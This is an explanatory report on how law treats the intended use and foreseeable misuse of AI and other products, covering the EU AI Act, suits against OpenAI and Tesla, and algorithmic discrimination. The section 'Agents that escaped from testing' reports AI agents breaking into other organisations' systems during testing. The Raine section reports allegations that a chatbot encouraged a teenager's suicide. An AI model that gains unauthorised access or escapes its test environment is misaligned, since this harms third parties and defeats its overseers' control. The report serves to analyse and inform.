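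Intention does matter for near misses. Firms must also report a malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet specifications or perform as intended, and refer to 21 CFR 801.4 for the meaning of "intended". If UpDoc calculated the wrong dose and a nurse caught it, that could be a reportable malfunction. If UpDoc gave a correct answer that misled a patient who was using it for an unintended purpose, the firm might not have to report it unless the patient was hurt.

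Recalls are also evidence that someone has found a problem serious enough to correct. Most are voluntary, and for software the firm may issue an update or a new warning instead of removing the product from the hospital. A firm that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must normally tell the FDA within ten working days. Investigators can use recall records to find hazards that testing missed, such as a dosing error that appears only with one brand of glucose meter.

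Injury reports alone are not enough to compare how dangerous two devices are. Suppose one device has 12 reports among 100,000 users and another has three among 5,000. The rates are 1.2 and 6 per 10,000 users, so the device with fewer reports looks five times as dangerous. Even that comparison assumes that users of both devices report injuries equally often and that the devices caused the injuries. The FDA cautions that a report does not establish how often an event occurs or what caused it.

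The largest gap again comes from intended use, because these duties apply only to devices. If the hospital's chatbot is intended only as a guide to opening hours, no device rule requires the company or the hospital to report the case of the man who went back to bed.

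## Foreseeable use and misuse in AI regulation and product liability

Device law begins with what a maker intends its product to do. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that covers AI in nearly every industry, does too, but it also requires some providers to plan for unintended uses that they could have predicted. American courts face a similar question when a company argues that it should not have to pay for an injury because the customer used its product wrongly.

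### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online text of the EU AI Act's definitions, defines *intended purpose* as the use for which the provider intends an AI system, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation are the evidence for this purpose. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or predictable interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The term does not imply wrongdoing. Patients who rely on a hospital's opening-hours chatbot to decide whether they need emergency care are misusing it in this sense.

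Intended purpose largely decides whether a system is *high-risk*, the class with the heaviest duties short of a ban. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or because its provider intends it for a listed sensitive use, such as sorting job applications, judging creditworthiness or triaging emergency patients. Foreseeable misuse matters only after this classification, because the duty to analyse it falls on providers of high-risk systems. A company that sells a triage assistant must therefore study how tired night staff might misuse it, but a company that sells a chatbot meant to give opening hours has no such duty, even if many people use it for triage.

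Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of the triage assistant to first identify the risks of using it as intended, such as ranking a heart attack below a sprained ankle. The provider then estimates the risks both in intended use and under foreseeable misuse, for example when a receptionist uses the assistant because no nurse is on duty. It reconsiders these risks as evidence arrives from actual use and adopts measures against them. Changes to the design take priority over controls, warnings and training for deployers, so requiring a nurse's login would be better than adding a sentence to the manual. However, according to Recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a provider need not train a system further to deal with foreseeable misuse, although the preamble encourages providers to consider it.

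In post-market monitoring, the provider must collect and review experience from its system's use to find out whether anything needs correcting. It must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. The Act defines serious incidents to include those that lead "directly or indirectly" to a death or serious harm to health, and it makes no exception for unintended uses.

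Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of July 8, postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply to systems on the list of sensitive uses from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts, from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2027. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, the Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of technical standards, but the legislators settled on fixed dates. Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

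### When somebody changes the purpose

Buyers may use a system for a purpose its provider did not intend. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in July, a deployer or other third party takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the hospital told patients to ask the opening-hours chatbot whether they needed emergency care, the hospital would probably become the provider of a triage system. The company would then no longer be that system's provider, but it would still have to cooperate by handing over technical documentation, describing known limitations and failures, and giving the hospital access for testing.

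This seems fair when somebody has deliberately chosen the more dangerous use. It is harder to apply when patients repurpose the chatbot themselves and the hospital merely notices, because it isn't clear that anyone has modified the intended purpose, so perhaps nobody acquires the duties.

The company can also free itself of the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. In a hypothetical example from CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, Microsoft forbids customers to use Copilot, its general-purpose assistant, for filtering job applications, but an employee screens CVs with it anyway. The employer might then have become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it, which Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, calls a "massive time bomb". The employer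 would need technical documents that only Microsoft has, but the ban would have removed Microsoft's duty under that rule to supply them. Article 25 also requires suppliers of AI components to agree in writing on what help they will give, but an employer is unlikely to get such an agreement for a use that its supplier prohibits.

### Models with no single purpose

The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. This definition works for a triage assistant, which can be tested on how well it ranks patients. But a general-purpose model can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", so it has no single purpose to test it against, and a list of its foreseeable misuses could go on indefinitely. If the provider gives the purpose as "general assistance", hardly any use counts as misuse. The provider can instead write a long list of exclusions that places most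 dangerous uses outside the purpose, while knowing that people will continue with them.

The legislators responded by dividing responsibility among the companies involved. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes companies that provide foundation models, those that fine-tune them, those that integrate them into products, and those that deploy the products. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's annotated *Article 25*, general-purpose systems may serve as high-risk systems by themselves or as components of other high-risk systems, and responsibility should be shared fairly along the chain.

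For the most capable models, the Act largely stops relying on intended purpose. Their providers must assess and reduce *systemic risk*, a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or its actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, rights or society. This is close to judging a model by its effects, including those that have not happened yet. But the threshold is high enough that a chatbot that led a few dozen patients to stay at home would probably fall below it. The chatbot would also fall outside the high-risk rules if nobody intended it for medical use.

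### Agents that escaped from testing

The Act regulates products, so most of its duties depend on whether somebody has supplied one. *Placing on the market* means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. *Putting into service* means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or for the provider's own use. Research, testing and development before either event are exempt. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned trials that involve human participants and have official approval.

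In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at two companies got into other organisations' computers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed a similar incident in September. None of the companies had intended these break-ins.

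In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that the Commission's AI Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and had sent both companies requests for information. Among other things, it asked whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report on the dispute over the EU AI Act's exemption for development and testing. Scannell argued that the Act plainly doesn't cover these stages, and that it would be a stretch to describe an agent as "put into service" because it had escaped. An unnamed Commission official accepted that the AI Office would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that it could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission likens this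 to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The Commission told Soares that the duty to reduce systemic risk runs from the start of a model's main training until its retirement.

Scannell has the stronger argument about the exemption's wording, which depends on a model's commercial status and not on where its effects are felt. A company doesn't supply a product by losing control of it. The Commission's case is stronger when it comes to the rule's purpose, since a rule about loss of control would be of little use if it lapsed whenever a company lost control before launch. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the exemption more narrowly, as covering the period before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, a company that had already deployed an agent internally could not rely on the exemption, although Apollo sees remaining uncertainty about general-purpose models used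 internally.

As of December 6, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings and was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission might open proceedings in December or January, and that fines could reach 3 percent of yearly sales.

### How product liability treats misuse

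Regulators can act before anyone is hurt, while product liability law lets people injured by a product claim damages from those who made or sold it. A claim in *negligence* requires proof that the maker failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, the injured person must prove that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless.

A defect may affect a single item, such as a bicycle with a cracked frame. In a *design defect*, every item shares the danger because it comes from the design. In a *failure to warn*, the danger might have been acceptable if the maker had told people about it. Because copies of a program are identical, AI cases are mostly about design and warnings.

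California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are pending, allows a plaintiff to prove a design defect in two ways, which its supreme court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978. The plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Or the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Although this second test is a form of strict liability, it resembles negligence because the jury considers the cost and feasibility of a safer design. It differs from negligence in that the jury examines the product instead of the maker's conduct, and the maker has the burden of proof.

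Product liability law dealt with foreseeable misuse well before AI. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a driver suffered head injuries when a collision pushed the steering column of his Chevrolet Corvair towards him. General Motors argued that collisions were not an intended use of its cars. But the federal appeals court held that collisions are a predictable result of driving, so carmakers must take reasonable care to limit the injuries that collisions cause.

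Makers still have a defence of misuse. In California, misuse clears a maker of all responsibility only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Any chair maker can foresee that people will misuse a kitchen chair by standing on it to change a light bulb, but not by propping up a car with it. In cases between these extremes, juries can reduce the damages in proportion to the user's share of the blame, under a rule called *comparative fault*.

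### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. Adam had begun using ChatGPT for homework. His parents' central allegation is that the chatbot validated and encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law, an organisation representing the family.

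The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) contains seven claims. Four allege design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The others are for unfair business practices, wrongful death, and the losses Adam suffered before he died. The family argued that design features such as memory, displays of empathy and a tendency to agree with users kept Adam talking to the chatbot and away from people who could have helped. They alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that the conversations continued. In October 2025 they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules for conversations about self-harm before his death.

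OpenAI answered in November 2025 that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". In its terms, OpenAI required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards, and told users not to rely on its output as their only source of truth. The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had shown signs of serious risk for years before he used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as it was designed to work.

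OpenAI's defence seems weak as an argument that nobody could have foreseen such use. A company has no reason to prohibit a use it cannot imagine, and OpenAI had built safeguards for conversations about suicide because it expected them to happen. Teenagers who do homework with a chatbot and then confide in it are behaving much as one would predict. The terms of use are somewhat better evidence that OpenAI warned users, but a jury may doubt that a 16-year-old read them, and may ask why a system that could detect the danger in his messages did not end the conversation.

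The repeated referrals to help are a more serious point. They suggest the safeguards sometimes worked, and they bear on whether the chatbot caused Adam's death, which is a question of evidence separate from foreseeability. Even if a jury found him partly at fault, that would ordinarily reduce the damages rather than end the claim.

The case has since become part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026 a judge coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI and stayed them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In July the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the number, by then about two dozen, could soon reach 50 or more. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. Three more suits that Tech Justice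 Law (2026) announced in October are likely to join it. One concerns a 15-year-old whose family alleges he had no history of mental illness, which may make it harder for OpenAI to point to earlier signs of risk. The first verdict on the misuse defence may come from a separate case about whether ChatGPT contributed to a man's suicide, which a federal judge refused to halt in April (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

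### Character.AI and the Florida cases

Before a court considers foreseeability, a chatbot company can argue that product liability does not apply because a chatbot's words are speech, not a product. The first important ruling on this came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app for role-playing with chatbots. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

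According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), plaintiffs increasingly aim their complaints at guardrails, default settings, marketing and the steps a system takes when a user is in danger, to make the case look like one about a product. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, courts ask whether a particular feature works like something product law already covers, without deciding whether all software is a product. This approach fits Raine well, because an alarm that detects a danger and does nothing is a familiar kind of defect.

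Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. The judge's order had only allowed the case to continue, so no court decided whether the design was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

Another Florida case tests how specifically a company must foresee misuse of its product. A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, and the widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss her suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. The widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI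 In Shooting Suit*.

Foreseeability usually concerns a kind of harm, not a particular incident. General Motors did not need to know which Corvair would crash. OpenAI may well be right that nobody there knew of this man's plan, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can be sure that a few of them intend violence. It is harder to say what the company could have done about it. Many people ask about guns or crowded places for innocent reasons, and courts are traditionally reluctant to hold a seller responsible for a customer's deliberate crime. But a chatbot company keeps a record of the conversation, whereas a gun shop usually has no contact with its customer after the sale. If the gunman's questions, taken together, pointed clearly to an attack, OpenAI might have known of his plan had it arranged to look, though that would have meant monitoring everyone else's private conversations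 too.

State governments have brought broader claims. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, and also seeks to hold Altman personally liable (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks the suit gives other plaintiffs a model to follow, whether or not it succeeds. On October 14, eight more states announced separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Oregon sued in November and is seeking at least $2 billion in damages (OPB, 2026, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*).

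### Drivers who did not supervise Autopilot

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided the blame between a company and a user who ignored its instructions. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but Tesla told drivers to keep watching the road and be ready to take over. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

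Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. He had taken his eyes off the road, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The plaintiffs did not dispute that he had been careless. They argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways yet let drivers turn it on elsewhere, that the company did too little to check that drivers were paying attention, and that its marketing led drivers to trust the system too much.

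McGee's carelessness was predictable. In 2017 the US National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that Tesla and other carmakers restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. In 2024 the federal road safety regulator concluded that drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could do, and that this had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes, at least 13 of them fatal. That finding came too late to show what Tesla knew in 2019, but it indicates that McGee's was not an isolated case.

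On August 1, 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla's bill was therefore:

(0.33 × $129 million) + $200 million ≈ $243 million

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had already said that it would appeal.

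The jury found the driver twice as much at fault as Tesla, but the company still had to pay because a better design could have allowed for his misuse. The size of the award also shows that intention and knowledge still matter. The compensation depended on the defect and the harm, but more than four-fifths of what Tesla owed was punitive damages, which Florida law reserves for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. If the jury had attributed the same crash to an honest design mistake, Tesla would have owed only the compensation, about $43 million.

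Benavides is a helpful precedent for the Raine family on one point, because a warning in the manual did not protect Tesla when the company could have built in a check. It is less helpful on others, since the people the Tesla hit had never used Autopilot or agreed to anything, whereas OpenAI can point to Adam's own conduct. The Florida State University case is closer to Benavides in this respect, because the widow's husband never accepted ChatGPT's terms. But the gunman acted deliberately, while the Tesla driver was inattentive, so it is easier for OpenAI to argue that the gunman's choice broke the chain of causation.

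### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, answers some of these questions in advance. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, while the 1985 directive it replaces still applies to older products. The new directive expressly covers software, and therefore AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It imposes strict liability for death and injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health.

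A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after release, and the needs of the people it is meant for. The preamble extends foreseeable use to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, giving the examples of a machine operator whose concentration lapses and the predictable behaviour of children. A driver reaching for his phone and a teenager confiding in a homework tool are clearly misuse of this kind. A maker cannot use its terms of service to exclude this liability, but courts may reduce the damages if the injured person was also at fault.

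The directive covers more systems than the AI Act's rule on foreseeable misuse, because it isn't limited to high-risk ones. If the opening-hours chatbot came on the market after the deadline, the family of a man who had stayed at home and died could sue the company, even though it didn't intend the chatbot for medical use. The family would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and had caused his death. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the family shows that they are likely. The court can also order the company to disclose evidence.

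Makers can avoid liability by proving that they never placed the product on the market, or that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove the second defence. The first defence matters for AI agents that escape from testing. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Free University of Brussels, told Soares that a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the company's will. With AI, he said, this raises the question of whether not wanting the escape is enough, or whether someone should examine what the company did to prevent it. If not wanting it were enough, a laboratory could use this defence even if it had been careless.

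The Commission also proposed a companion directive on AI in 2022 that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but in 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing the proposal.

### American bills and the argument over deterrence

The United States has no federal law of this kind, and proposals in Congress differ on whether to expand or limit developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people, states and the federal government sue AI developers under product liability for defective design or inadequate warnings. It would also stop developers from waiving their liability by contract. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would protect developers from civil liability when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish enough about how the products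 work and where they fail. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that after the agents' break-ins, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

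The senators argued that liability would give companies a stronger incentive to prevent harm. A hypothetical chatbot shows how this can work and how it can go wrong. The chatbot saves each user $50 worth of time a year and earns its maker $1 per user. Foreseeable misuse causes injuries that average $2 per user, and a safeguard that costs 50 cents per user would halve them. Without liability, the maker has no financial reason to buy the safeguard, although it prevents twice as much harm as it costs. Under a negligence rule, the maker would buy it, because a court would find the maker careless otherwise. The maker would then owe nothing for the remaining injuries and keep a profit of 50 cents per user. If the maker had to pay for every injury, it would also buy the safeguard but would still lose 50 cents per user. Unless it could raise its price, it would withdraw the chatbot, and users would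 lose a product whose value to them far exceeded the harm it caused.

A defender of strict liability would reply that people who save $50 can afford a small charge, and that without it the injured bear the losses for everyone else's convenience. That argument is persuasive when a product has paying customers, but less so when it is free or mostly benefits people who never pay its maker.

Some evidence that liability can suppress useful products comes from a situation much like that of a general-purpose model. In the early 1990s, American suppliers of the plastics used in medical implants faced many lawsuits over implants that other companies had made. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), found that innovation in implants then fell sharply, while the suppliers' own innovation in plastics did not. The suppliers had large markets elsewhere,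 so they could abandon a small and risky one. A company that licenses a language model to thousands of businesses might similarly forbid all medical uses, including good ones, if it were liable for each of them.

Liability can also make users less careful. In 1994 Congress ended most claims against makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), found that planes became less likely to have an accident after passing that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care once they could no longer expect to sue. This is a good reason to leave part of the cost with people who can control the risk, as the jury did with McGee. It has little bearing on cases involving a suicidal teenager, since ending his parents' right to sue would not make him more careful.

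Lawsuits also cost companies money even when they win. Chambers points out that a company that eventually wins may still have to disclose its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments long before trial. This burdens the company and may lead it to write less down. But disclosure may be the most useful result of liability for everyone else, because the public would otherwise have little chance of learning what the company had foreseen.

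## Discrimination judged by motive and by result

In the Tesla case, the company had to pay because Autopilot was defective, and most of the amount depended on the jury's view of the company's conduct. American discrimination law separates effects from intentions more sharply and lets people sue employers over either.

*Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. The plaintiff must prove that the trait was the reason but need not prove ill will. If a warehouse manager turns women away to spare their backs, his company is as liable as if he disliked them. *Disparate impact* means that a rule or tool disproportionately burdens a protected group, whatever the motive. If the manager hires only people over six feet tall because he thinks they stack shelves better, he will hire very few women, and his company may be liable for that too.

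### Griggs and Davis

Until July 1965, the Duke Power Company openly confined Black workers at a North Carolina power plant to its labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job elsewhere in the plant. On the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect and made this illegal, the company began to require newcomers to the better-paid departments to pass two aptitude tests, in addition to having a high school diploma. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men.

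The lower courts found that Duke Power had not adopted its diploma and test requirements in order to discriminate, and the company paid most of the tuition for employees who went back to school. The US Supreme Court still ruled against it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* in 1971. Employees without diplomas were already doing the better jobs well, and the company had not shown that either requirement measured the ability to do them. The Court held that "good intent or absence of discriminatory intent" does not redeem tests that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and are unrelated to job capability.

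The company introduced its tests on the day it had to stop segregating, which made its motives suspect, but the Court left the finding of good faith in place. Its reasoning therefore has to apply to honest employers as well as those with hidden motives. Title VII forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", a phrase quoted in Coffield Law's *Griggs v. Duke Power*.

Five years later, the Court declined to apply the same rule to constitutional claims. *Washington v. Davis* (1976) concerned Test 21, a vocabulary and reading test on which applicants to the Washington, D.C., police had to score at least 40 out of 80. Black applicants failed it at four times the rate of white applicants, and nobody had checked whether it predicted good policing. An appeals court applied *Griggs* and ruled for the applicants. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a law or official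 act is not unconstitutional solely because it burdens one race more than another. It must also have a discriminatory purpose, and the police department's record suggested the opposite, since the department had sought out Black recruits, who had made up 44 percent of its intake since 1969.

The Court worried that an effects standard would require judges to review the many taxes, licensing rules and welfare laws that weigh more heavily on poor people, and therefore on Black Americans on average. It left legislators free to adopt this stricter standard, as Congress had for employers. Results still count as evidence under the Constitution. The Court said that judges may often infer a discriminatory purpose from all the relevant facts, including a heavier burden on one race, in a passage highlighted on the teaching site Open Casebook.

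In a 1979 case about a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of whom were men, the Court added that purpose means acting because of an effect, not merely in spite of it. The doctrine of double effect draws a similar distinction. Under the Court's rule, legislators who know exactly whom a law will hurt can still pass it, as long as they don't aim to hurt those people.

### The three steps of an impact claim

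Congress wrote the rule from Griggs into Title VII in 1991, and a claim now has three steps:

1. *Disparity.* The applicant identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes a significant disparity between groups.
2. *Business justification.* The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. *Less discriminatory alternative.* Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

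Suppose that a call centre uses software to screen applicants, and that the software marks people down for gaps in their employment. It passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio of the two pass rates is:

(40 ÷ 100) ÷ (60 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.67

Under the *four-fifths rule*, which federal agencies adopted in their 1978 guidelines, enforcers generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. The call centre's ratio is well below that, so the centre would need to explain the disparity.

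The ratio alone is not enough, partly because it ignores the size of the groups. If six of ten men and four of ten women had passed, the ratio would also be 0.67. But if everyone had an even chance of passing, luck alone would produce a gap of at least two people about half the time. With 100 people in each group, the same pass rates would give a gap of 20, and luck would produce a gap that large less than 1 percent of the time. The rule can also miss real disparities. A tool that passes 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.9, yet luck could hardly explain a gap of 500. The result also depends on whether one compares pass rates or failure rates. If 98 percent of men and 92 percent of women pass, the ratio of pass rates is 0.94, which easily satisfies the rule, although women fail four times as often.

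The ratio also doesn't show whether the software chooses staff well. Suppose the call centre finds that past hires with gaps stayed as long and handled calls as well as everyone else. The penalty for gaps then has no business justification, and the company loses the case. If people with gaps did tend to quit early, the company could justify the penalty, but the women might propose ignoring gaps spent caring for children. If that version predicted quitting equally well and passed 55 men and 50 women, the ratio would rise to 0.91. An employer that refused such a change would lose, even without proof of why it refused.

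### A health-care algorithm that left out race

A model can discriminate by race even when race is kept out of its data, though developers often assume it cannot. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed this in software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as attention from specialist nurses. The software's aim was benign, and race was not an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and the hospital automatically considered the top 3 percent for the programme.

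The researchers compared about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large academic hospital. Among patients who scored right at the cutoff, Black patients had about 4.8 chronic illnesses each, 26 percent more than white patients, who had about 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings confirmed that the Black patients were sicker. The software had predicted costs accurately for both groups, but using cost as a stand-in for illness understated how sick Black patients were. They cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of patients above the cutoff rose from 18 to 47 percent.

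The researchers then trained models on the same data to predict different things. Black patients made up 14 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was costs and 27 percent when it was chronic illnesses. The software's manufacturer reproduced the original disparity in a national sample of 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it found that a target combining health and cost reduced the disparity by 84 percent.

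An insurer has a real business reason to predict costs, so the software might have passed the justification step of an impact claim. It would have had more trouble with the search for an alternative, because hospitals already held the data for a better target. The designers wanted to help sick people, so asking about their intentions would not have revealed the problem. It would have been more useful to ask what they had told the model to predict, and someone could have done so before release.

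Within days of publication, New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, the manufacturer's parent company, telling it to show that the software did not discriminate or stop using it. In 2021 members of the research team published a guide advising hospitals to compare what each of their algorithms predicts with what they want to know. A 2024 federal rule required health providers to look for decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. That search would have missed the 2019 software, which did not use race as an input, but the rule's general ban on discrimination would still have applied.

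### Mobley v. Workday

Workday, a California company, sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 and that employers rejected him every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing as a contractor for Hewlett Packard.

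In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his claims of discriminatory impact go ahead. Mobley had argued that Workday was aware of its tools' effects, but the judge followed earlier rulings that being aware of a harmful effect is not the same as intending it.

Workday also argued that it only sells software and that discrimination law covers employers. The judge asked its lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that sells employers a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling them what it does. The employers would have no discriminatory intent, so if the law did not reach the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. The judge held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's *agent* when the employer has handed it a traditional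 function such as rejecting applicants. A company that sells spreadsheets would not be an agent, even if an employer used one to filter out everybody over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

Mobley's repeated rejections were enough to start a case, but they are weak evidence of what caused them. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications (BIN 1230, Columbus, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). If every application had that chance of success, about 1 in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. Many people apply that often, so some will be rejected every time, and this is more likely for those whose applications are weak.

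In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join his age discrimination claim. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that she treated the use of Workday's recommendation system as a single policy, and losing the chance to compete on equal terms as a shared injury. In March 2026 she confirmed that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims over age (HR Dive, 2026). In June she let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software can detect signs of illness such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies the allegations and says its tools consider only qualifications.

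On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and not to let the plaintiffs represent several wider classes of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of those who joined. The data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and their expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday adds that applicants reported the same silence and rejections from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

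That last comparison is the right kind, because employers without the feature indicate what might have happened anyway. But it is crude, because most applications fail at any employer, so people will report rejections from both groups even if the feature halves older applicants' chances of success. Measuring the effect requires comparing success rates by age at similar employers with and without the feature. After more than three years of litigation, nobody has published such a comparison, and the judge will not hear the two motions until March 9, 2027.

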